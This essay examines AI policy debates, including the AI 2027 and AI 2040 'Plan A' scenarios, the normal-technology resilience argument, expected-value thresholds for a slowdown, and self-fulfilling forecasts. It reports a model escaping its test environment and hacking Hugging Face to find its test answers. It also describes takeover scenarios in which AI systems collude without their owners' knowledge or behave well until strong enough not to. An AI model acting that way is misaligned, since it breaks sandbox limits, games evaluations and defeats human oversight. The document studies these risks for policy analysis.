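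The curve also forecast only when AI could do programmers' work much faster and more cheaply than they can. It has no bearing on how a committee would vote or whether an AI system would turn against its makers. Readers impressed by the graphs may also trust these parts of the story, which rest on judgement and the exercises. So the charge of undue authority seems fair as a warning to readers, even if the authors never claimed to have calculated the ending.

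### What readers have made of it

Readers have drawn quite different conclusions from AI 2027. The MIRI piece concludes that there is a small but real chance that superintelligence is decades away, and adds its own recommendation that people push hard for a slowdown to make this more likely. One blogger read AI 2027 as a pitch to OpenAI's investors, since the company needs them to believe in a future much like the one in the story. The blogger didn't accuse Kokotajlo of working for OpenAI, whose non-disparagement agreement he had refused to sign, but thought he was still caught up in its way of seeing things.

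Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its later work, raises a third worry. He thinks the team's focus on a race with China reinforces a harmful idea. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. He said the team writes about the race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms and the team wants to start from their view.

AI 2027's authors can't have intended all of these uses, so the uses are weak evidence of their motives. I think the evidence fits people who tried to forecast honestly and also hoped the forecast would worry readers. Nothing in it shows that they changed the forecast to make a slowdown look better, though the title and the pair of endings are more alarming than the probabilities behind them.

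### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A* has six authors, led by Larsen. Alexander rewrote some of it but isn't an author. The story assumes that the US government makes wise choices, while everyone else, including China, acts as the authors would expect in real life.

In the story, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. In 2029 the new president offers China a deal, and China accepts, partly because it is behind and would be glad of an enforced tie. Inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres, and all training of new AI systems stops for about six months. In 80,000 Hours' interview, Kokotajlo gives four principles for what follows:

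- Companies may not let AI systems improve themselves in a rapid loop, so that progress continues at something like its past pace.
- Everyone publishes how they train their AI systems and what happens in their research data centres. Conversations with customers stay private.
- Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single company or government has a monopoly.
- If the deal collapses, both sides lose the data centres they have built since it began.

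The last principle exists because computing power keeps growing during the deal. If the two countries resumed racing in 2034 with a hundred times as many chips, they would go perhaps ten times faster than in 2029. The authors therefore want each country to hold a switch that can destroy the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

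The rest of the plan depends on inspections. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) argues that these are possible because only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and most existing chips are in buildings that use as much electricity as a power station produces. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips. Under the plan, AI then improves under supervision until about 2035, when it matches the best human experts and the two governments pause its development. Large numbers of these systems spend the next few years working on the alignment problem inside data centres they can't leave. Around 2040, when people have good reason to trust them, governments let AI systems guard things like nuclear weapons, and development continues to superintelligence.

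### Why 2040 and not 2030

The story's default date for superintelligence, 2030, was Larsen's median when the project began. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects it sooner, but the team is uncertain and wanted its two scenarios to cover different dates.

The ten years of delay are a compromise. Kokotajlo thinks it is absurd to expect anyone to solve alignment in three months, and suspects that human researchers without AI help would need more than a decade. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people.

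Alexander gives three reasons for not waiting much longer. Arms agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in 2026. The team also calculates that a country which hid the missing 1.5% of chips could secretly build a dangerous AI system in somewhat more than ten years. Finally, as chips and methods improve, university laboratories will eventually be able to do what takes a giant data centre today, and inspectors can't watch them all.

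These arguments support a delay of a decade or two, but not 2040 in particular. Alexander says that the final step to superintelligence comes so soon after the handover only for the sake of the story. He thinks people should give the AI systems until 2100 if they ask for that long to be sure. Ngo had advised the team to remove every date later than the signing of the deal, but the team put one in the title. He worries that many people will remember only that the authors want to hand power to AI by 2040.

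### Testing a policy by writing it out

AI 2027's authors test plans by writing down what would happen month by month, a method they call "scenario scrutiny". This exposes gaps in many ambitious plans for AI that sound sensible in a paragraph. A call for a treaty, for instance, leaves out who counts the chips and what happens in the week after someone cheats. Kokotajlo compares the method to the war games that military planners use. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played through their plan, and the player in charge of the American side ambushed their fleet from the north. The officers dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they ambushed the fleet in the actual battle.

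The Japanese planners had an opponent whose job was to beat them, while whoever writes a scenario decides what both sides do. Writing out a plan can show that its parts fit together, but not that China would sign. The team's exercises are closer to a real test. Kokotajlo recalled in his 80,000 Hours interview that in about two of them, the players restricted computing power for years without learning much about alignment. Then a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

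Publishing the details has also helped, because people could not have criticised a vaguer plan. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China. He thinks this order is both more likely and a better strategy, and he says he changed his mind mostly because of other people's feedback.

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objected that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The team replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that "the exact opposite" is true. Alexander's account supports the team, since he says its members would recommend going slower or faster if the situation in the 2030s called for it.

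### The forecasts inside the recommendation

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the scenario as a positive vision "that involves more freaky predictions". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything in it except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed those recommendations.

In practice, it is hard to tell the story's predictions from its authors' recommendations. In the story, the American government pays its citizens a dividend from the profits of AI and sends much smaller sums to people abroad. The authors recommend a dividend and some foreign aid, but they only expect the unequal shares, and in the long run they would like everyone to get the same amount. Readers can't tell this from the story alone. Kokotajlo said that he felt "a bit bad" about the problem, which a supplement tries to address.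 Ngo calls the result an optimistic forecast, because the authors left out both what they thought undesirable and what they thought implausible. When something good is missing, readers can't tell whether the authors dislike it or think it implausible.

The case for the plan also depends on forecasts of what would happen under the alternatives. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates, which assume that the United States attempts each policy from early 2029. Hamamoto also reports how likely five of the authors think each policy is to happen.

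| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
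| D | Races at close to full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than the plans below it. Most of Plan A's advantage comes from the bottom row. Someone who expects AI to stay normal might give racing a 95% chance of avoiding a takeover, in which case a treaty that reached 72% would be a terrible idea. Alexander accepts that the case for Plan A depends on the forecast. If the world is only on course for some useful inventions in the 2040s, he writes, "I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters".

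The authors also disagree about how safe their plan is. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, while Lifland's figure implies a 28% chance of a takeover. The figures may differ partly because Lifland's covers attempts that go badly. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the first years of the deal.

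Forecasts of whether governments would adopt the plan can change quickly. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. Afterwards, according to the host of the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo raised his odds for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut those for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He thinks full research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan, though it is also the part he argued for most strongly among his coauthors.

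In the version Hamamoto describes, American output grows by about 50% in 2032, and the dividend rises from $45,000 a person that year to about $1 million in 2035. Alexander gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. 80,000 Hours reports that only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, whereas Hamamoto gives an employment rate of 17% in 2038. The team has kept revising the text, which may explain some of the differences. All the versions rest on the same argument, that once machines can do nearly all human work, factories can double the workforce every year or so by building more machines. The authors expect countries to agree to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, which would still allow an economy to grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

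Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, doubts that the economic boom will follow even if the technology arrives on time, and so he wonders about the policies that the boom helps to justify. His doubt matters little for some of them, such as chip inspections, which would work just as well in an economy that grew by 4%. It matters more for Alexander's main argument for the slow path, which is that it would still be faster than anything enthusiasts for rapid progress now hope for. That would not be true without the boom. The dividend also depends on the boom, and if most jobs disappeared without one, the people who had lost them would have little to live on.

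### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares do not try to separate forecast from recommendation. They predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. They conclude that governments should ban its development everywhere, put large collections of advanced chips under international supervision and be ready to uphold the ban by force. They offer the book's fictional story about an AI system called Sable as an illustration, and their argument doesn't depend on its details.

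Their forecast is conditional and has no date, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. It is also close to certain, so less argument is needed to get from it to a recommendation. In the umbrella calculation, the chance of rain is almost 1 and the soaking kills everyone, so nearly any sacrifice is justified and the main remaining question is whether the umbrella works. Plan A gives lower odds of disaster that vary with the policy, so it has to compare several policies.

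A ban of this kind is close to what *AI 2040* calls Plan S, for "shut it all down". In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would move towards Plan S if he saw evidence that the United States and China could keep a deal stable for decades.

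## Whether the recommendations follow from the forecasts

Writers on AI often go from a forecast to a policy in one step. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), for example, discusses the American government's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell certain advanced chips to China. It argues that AI progress has plateaued and superintelligence isn't close, so strict export controls may achieve little except cutting American suppliers off from the world's largest chip market. Progress had not plateaued, but the policy wouldn't have followed from the forecast anyway. Someone who expects no superintelligence might still want to keep the chips from China's army, and someone who expects it next year might think smugglers make the controls useless. The two main camps make longer arguments, but they also leave out steps.

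### The case for a slowdown

Kokotajlo's short version, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, is that superintelligence is probably only a few years away, that none of the default paths through it is safe, and that a verified deal between the United States and China is the least bad plan he knows of. Delay helps, he told Axios, because it gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

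1. Unless governments intervene, superintelligence will probably arrive within a few years.
2. If it arrives that soon, the likely result is an AI takeover or a world in which a few people hold nearly all the power.
3. Either result is far worse than waiting some years for the benefits of superintelligence.
4. A deal would slow down both countries.
5. Researchers would use the extra time to make superintelligence much safer.
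6. The deal would not create new dangers as bad as the ones it prevents.

The first two steps are the forecast, and the other four are bridge premises. Only the third step is purely about values. The other three bridge premises are mostly predictions about what a deal would do, and the team treats them as unsettled. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after *AI 2040*, Larsen (2026) listed research that would help show whether the plan is feasible and desirable, and asked for rival plans in the same detail.

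A recent exchange shows how much depends on the fourth and fifth steps. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on pacing the development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop such AI first, the benefits are great and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

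Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He understands Amodei to believe that the right choices within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China is determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it can without losing.

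Amodei and Lifland both want to slow frontier AI development to some degree. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely. If it took one year, America could use part of its lead to work on the problem and wouldn't need China's agreement. Lifland's argument for a treaty therefore depends on forecasts of both how fast safety research will progress and when superintelligence will arrive.

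### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has six steps when written out:

1. AI will take decades to transform the economy, and people will keep control of it.
2. The main dangers therefore come from people who use AI for their own ends.
3. Limits on who can build powerful AI would keep it from such people for only a few months.
4. The same limits would concentrate power and weaken other defences.
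5. Governments, companies and public services can build those other defences soon enough.
6. A state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Slow diffusion appears only in the first step. Someone could reject slow diffusion and still accept the third and fourth steps, which are claims about *nonproliferation*. Nonproliferation policies limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through licences for developers, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

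The claim that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI is normal depends mainly on the fourth step. If only a few licensed companies may build powerful models, those companies gain market power, and inequality and concentrated power are among the worst things AI can bring in a normal world. Thousands of products would run on the same few models, so one flaw would expose them all, as when worms in the 2000s could spread through so many computers because they all ran Microsoft Windows. Defenders would lose tools that determined attackers could still build. Only the licensed companies' own researchers could study the most advanced systems closely. A government that had relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other protections in place when someone leaked a model or found a cheap way to train one.

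Kapoor and Narayanan also consider the loss of liberty in their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. They give three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary". It acts on expected harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. It restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance by emergency decree. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

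Their examples come from earlier technologies. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

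These cases show that governments overreach but can also retreat. A restriction that lasts ten years does much less damage than a permanent one, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear the permanent kind. They argue that the world built its nuclear controls once but would need another set for each new digital technology with dangerous uses. Their one example of powers that grew and stayed is the surveillance that the FBI expanded in response to terrorist attacks with dynamite. So there is a real risk of lasting harm, but we can't tell from the historical record how large it is, and "much worse" remains a judgement.

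The argument against nonproliferation also applies to a somewhat different policy from the one the AI Futures Project recommends. The project wants to slow everyone who builds powerful AI, rather than restrict who may build it. Under Plan A, dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. In the team's reply to the 2025 essay, Alexander called the argument about open models a strawman. His team doesn't want to ban open-source AI while leaving the big companies alone. It expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, and argues that a treaty slowing them would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of takeover.

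The objections about market power and shared flaws therefore mostly don't apply to Plan A, but the objection about liberty does, because governments would decide when anyone may train a more capable system. The claim that controls gain only months of delay also needs adjusting. Rivals catch up within months partly because the leading companies keep publishing models and selling access to them. If nobody trained a better system, rivals would have nothing to copy and would have to develop one with hidden chips, which the team estimates would be much slower. Both sides expect inspections to become less practical as training gets cheaper, but they disagree about how quickly a deal would weaken.

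### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose the future holds one of two worlds. In one, AI develops fast and is dangerous, and in the other it is a normal technology. Let p be the probability of the dangerous world. Let B be the harm that a slowdown prevents there, after subtracting what the slowdown costs in that world, and let C be the harm that it does in the normal world. The slowdown is worth it when

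p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C).

The numbers in this example are invented. One official thinks a slowdown would prevent 60 units of harm in the dangerous world and cause 5 in the normal one, so she would favor it if the chance of the dangerous world were above 5/65, or about 8%. Her colleague thinks it would prevent only 20 and cause 30, so his threshold is 30/50, or 60%. Both believe there is a 20% chance of the dangerous world. By her figures, the slowdown would prevent an expected 12 units of harm and cause 4, while by his it would prevent 4 and cause 24. Debating AI timelines would not bring them closer, because they already agree about those.

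The officials could share the same morals and still have different values of B. Suppose both think that in the dangerous world AI would do 100 units of harm without a slowdown, and that a slowdown would itself do 10. She gives the slowdown a 70% chance of preventing the 100 units, so B is 70 − 10 = 60. He gives it 30%, so B is 20. For someone who gives it 5%, B is −5, and no probability of danger would justify the policy. The officials' values of C might differ because they are picturing different policies. She may have in mind a delay of a year or two, and he a permanent system of licences.

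Two people who accept her figures would both find the slowdown justified, even if one puts p at 10% and the other at 90%. Arguments about p matter most when the plausible estimates lie on both sides of the threshold. If the estimates ran from 1% to 50%, she would need a better forecast before deciding, but her colleague, whose threshold is higher, could already reject the slowdown.

The formula simplifies real decisions. A government can slow AI a little, reassess and change course, so C depends partly on how easily it can reverse the policy. The formula also puts deaths, lost income and lost freedom on a single scale, which many people think is impossible.

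### Whether risk probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply a usable probability of existential catastrophe from AI. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously between forecasters.

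Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The skilled forecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that officials can't interpret such numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They think an optimist's estimate should be about a thousand times lower.

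They also worry about putting values on the harm of extinction and on the benefits people would forgo under a restriction. If extinction counts as almost infinitely bad because it also prevents all future lives, even a minute probability of it outweighs everything else, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God. And nobody can reliably estimate those benefits, or even be sure that the restriction lowers the risk.

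This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a government that ignores the figures still has to choose a policy, and if it carries on as before, it acts as though p were below its threshold. A reader of the 2024 essay asked whether the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the essay that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. That is also a claim about probability, and it has no more support from past cases or theory than the forecasts they reject.

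Alexander makes a similar complaint in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his 2025 response for the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the probability of nuclear war as meaningful, yet forecasters disagree about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 are below 16% and a quarter are above 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the danger that AI might erode social trust, though no one has a precise model of how that would happen.

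Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is about the burden of proof. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, they say that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, while people who oppose the restriction have no matching duty. The April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute bases this on the principle in the sixth step above. Alexander asks whether their wish to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would pass the same test, since beliefs about discrimination are controversial too. His example is weaker than it looks, because courts have long dealt with proven cases of discrimination and nobody has yet seen an AI takeover. But he is right that a strict version of the principle would rule out much ordinary law. The later idea of a spectrum of extraordinary measures is easier to defend. It allows restrictions but requires stronger reasons for heavier ones, which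 amounts to raising the threshold.

A second reader pointed out that you can't tell from a single probability of doom what the forecaster assumed about efforts to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it. If they were sure to succeed, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect it. Judging a policy therefore requires two estimates of the risk, one with the policy and one without. Lifland's comparison of plans has this form, whether or not his numbers are right.

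### The precautionary reply

Alexander suspects that the category of "speculative" risk gives officials an excuse not to act. He compares the debate to one that the economist Tyler Cowen described on 3 March 2020, when Covid-19 was beginning to spread. One camp extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other noted that most alarming predictions fail and that this one depended on several unproven assumptions. Alexander thinks the second camp treated great uncertainty as a reason to "act as if you're certain that it's safe", and that people are repeating this mistake with AI.

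He anticipates the objection that he has picked a scare that came true over one that didn't, such as the panic about Halley's Comet in 1910. He replies that he is only asking people to use whatever judgement they have, without treating ignorance as reassurance. He also thinks they should start preparing early even if the danger is decades away. His examples include antibiotic-resistant bacteria and climate change, which nuclear power stations would have helped with if earlier governments had built them. Narayanan and Kapoor think early preparation has limits. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity would have been futile.

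The Covid comparison supports some measures better than others. In early March 2020, a government that ordered masks and tests risked wasting a modest amount of money, so even a small chance of a pandemic was enough to justify the order. Closing every school for a year would have needed far more evidence. Similarly, Alexander's argument makes a good case for preparing chip inspections or funding safety research now, but it doesn't show that p is high enough to justify a long halt to AI development.

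The case for waiting also depends on whether a warning would come in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones, so a system that misread its instructions would fail early, when it could do little damage. If they are right, waiting does little harm. Alexander's team thinks the most dangerous systems could behave well until they are strong enough not to need to, in which case the evidence would arrive too late to act on.

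Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *robust* policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. In 2024 they required policies to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and the first reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The question matters for open-weight models because Narayanan and Kapoor's cautious support for releasing them depends on being able to change course. A government could stop later releases, but it couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, so the policy isn't robust if the high-risk case is taken as seriously as the low-risk one.

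### Whether society can build resilience in time

Computer security is the best evidence for the fifth step in the resilience argument. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but defenders ended up ahead because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Similar defences can work in biology. A terrorist who gets advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. These measures help whether or not AI was involved.

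Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that this happens smoothly. They think government help might have reduced the damage in the early days of the internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

Kapoor and Narayanan's other claims make timing a harder problem for defenders than they acknowledge. If open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, defenders have only months between the appearance of a new attacking ability and its general availability. Attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, don't have to reorganise anything. Hospitals do, and by the pair's own account of diffusion, hospitals and government offices are among the slowest organisations to adopt new technology. The slower AI spreads through the economy, the longer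 the weakest defenders will stay exposed. Delaying the release of a dangerous model could therefore be part of resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, writing that testing models before release could give defenders more time and that restricting access might help in the short run.

Resilience needs legislation, money, early warning systems and agencies that cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the federal government isn't known for being good at these things. So they recommend a programme that they doubt it will carry out, just as Kokotajlo recommends a deal that he thinks unlikely. To compare resilience with a treaty fairly, each side should assume the same quality of government for both.

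Resilience would also work differently against a takeover. Alexander points out that giving defenders more AI systems doesn't help if those systems are as misaligned as the attackers'. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other without their owners' knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many defences lie outside AI systems, such as hardened infrastructure and rules about who may authorise a payment. How well these would hold depends on how capable the AI is, so the disagreement about resilience depends on the original forecast.

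### Thompson's half-agreement

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted half of the normal technology view. He praised the essay as one of the wisest pieces about AI and thought that the economic evidence mostly fitted it. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace, had more jobs and higher pay. Then he asked, "But what if it's wrong?" He noted that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be building better versions of itself by 2028.

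Thompson was much more worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI abilities that surprise even the developers. He thought these risks would justify "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. His position is consistent because, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, their arguments about jobs and misuse are separate.

Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that AI creates risks of misuse, and their reply was mostly about what the regulations would do. They asked how far Thompson would go, and whether he would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release or limit the movement of researchers between countries. They argued that if supporters of extraordinary measures can't name a limit, governments will keep asking for more power as AI improves.

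That is a reasonable demand, since nobody can estimate the cost of an unspecified policy. But their ranking of measures suggests that the disagreement may be smaller than it seems. They rank voluntary pre-release tests low on the scale of extraordinary interventions, call chip export controls "modest", and object most strongly to licensing and limits on open models. Thompson could support the first two and leave the rest until the evidence becomes more worrying. It is unclear whether he would, because he was vague about what he wanted.

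### What both sides recommend

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, contains six areas of agreement about what to do and some shared forecasts for the next few years. Most of the six agreements leave a larger question open.

| Both sides recommend | Still unresolved |
|---|---|
| Funding alignment research, while treating every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold if AI became much more capable than people |
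| Keeping today's AI from running critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres | Whether people should ever hand such systems over |
| Requiring developers to disclose safety measures, with independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and legal safety for outside researchers | What should happen when an audit finds a serious danger |
| Building technical expertise in government | What powers the experts should have |
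| Helping useful AI spread through the economy | Whether governments should hold back the most capable systems |
| Watching for rapid, secret improvement of AI inside a company | Whether this could produce superintelligence, and whether to stop it |

For measures such as audits, C is small, so even a slight chance of the dangerous world justifies them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want them in a normal world, because the public would still need to know what companies are doing. The joint essay takes no position on measures for which C is large on one side or the other, such as an international slowdown, licences for developers and the release of open models.

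The two sides agree on alignment only for the near term. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment can manage AI's effects, with alignment helping. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept this for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They would also consider giving AI important responsibilities one day, as in Plan A. The side that is more afraid of AI is also more willing to consider eventually handing it power, because that side expects AI to become capable enough for the question to arise.

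Several of the shared measures would produce evidence that the two sides could interpret differently. Suppose auditors find that a company's AI has started improving itself faster than anyone expected. Kokotajlo's team would probably take that as a reason to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect real-world obstacles to limit the process, might ask for publication of the results and closer monitoring. Before an audit, both sides could usefully write down which findings would make them support a pause.

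In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that if governments couldn't manage measures such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, there was little hope for far more radical ones. In their later reply to Thompson, they wrote that they had seen no concrete federal action even on these easier measures. But they also gave a reason to expect that some drastic restrictions would be easier to impose. Audits and early warning systems need money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can impose some restrictions alone, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the White House emergency powers over industry. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if policymakers neglect resilience now, they may later be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

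## How a published forecast can change its own outcome

Kapoor and Narayanan published that warning hoping that policymakers would stop it coming true, and Kokotajlo and colleagues hope the same for *AI 2027*. Social scientists have argued for about a century over whether a forecast can still be accurate once the people it concerns have read it. They mostly had banks, elections and commodity prices in mind, but their results apply to any forecast that its audience can act on.

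### Bank runs and oracles

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase and illustrated it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound. Then a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, and they queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so the withdrawals ruin the Last National within days. Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict.

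Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start and becomes true because people act on it. Whoever spread the belief can then point to the result as proof, which Merton calls a "reign of error". In his main example, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left many of these workers with few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions later admitted Black workers. That comparison is good evidence that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, but most forecasts don't allow a similar comparison.

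Often nobody can tell whether a self-fulfilling belief was false to begin with. *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (Mayli M., 2021) describes a coma patient whose brain tests point to a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and he dies. Without life support, he would have died even if longer treatment could have brought a good recovery, so his death isn't evidence that the prediction was right. It is therefore more useful to call a forecast self-fulfilling whenever publishing it makes the event more likely, whether or not it started out false.

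Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that prevents what it predicts, only in a footnote. In *Unended Quest*, the philosopher Karl Popper recalls using the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event. In the Greek myth, an oracle warns King Laius that his son will kill him. Laius abandons the baby to prevent this, but as a result Oedipus grows up without knowing his father and later kills him on the road, unaware of who he is. Popper thought for a time that this effect set the social sciences apart from the natural sciences, but he gave up that view because expectations can help to bring about their own fulfilment in biology too.

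### Allowing for the audience's reaction

Suppose a panel of experts announces that the probability of some disaster is p, and people's reactions then make the true probability

a + b × p.

Here a is the probability if the panel announces zero and nobody worries, and b measures how people react to the forecast. The forecast is self-defeating if b is negative, because alarm makes people careful, and self-fulfilling if b is positive, because alarm makes matters worse. The numbers below are invented.

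Suppose a is 0.5 and b is −0.4. The panel privately estimates the risk at 0.5 and announces that figure. Governments take precautions, which lowers the risk to 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the announced figure was too high. If the panel announces 0.3 instead, governments take fewer precautions and the risk is 0.38. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani describe this regress in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to a critic. The forecaster adjusts the forecast to account for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. The regress had led some writers to suspect that correct public forecasts of social events were impossible. According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct public forecasts were generally impossible in economics.

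The panel can escape the regress by looking for a number that will still be right after people have reacted to it. That number satisfies p = a + bp, so

p = a / (1 − b).

With these figures it is 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. If the panel announces 0.36, governments take just enough precautions to make the risk 0.36, so the forecast is *self-consistent*. The same formula works when alarm increases the risk. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, announcing 0.3 raises the risk to 0.42, and the self-consistent forecast is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

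In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that such a forecast exists under much more general conditions. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the result. R(P) is the outcome when a forecaster announces P. If R is continuous, so that small changes in the announcement never cause jumps in the outcome, and its values stay within fixed limits, then R(P) = P for at least one announcement. The proofs use a theorem from topology, but for a single probability a graph is enough. On a graph of the true probability against the announced one, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve can't start below the diagonal at 0 or end above it at 1, so if it has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the announcement is accurate.

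Simon wrote about election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Because voters come in whole numbers, his curve is actually a series of steps, but in a large electorate the steps are too small to matter.

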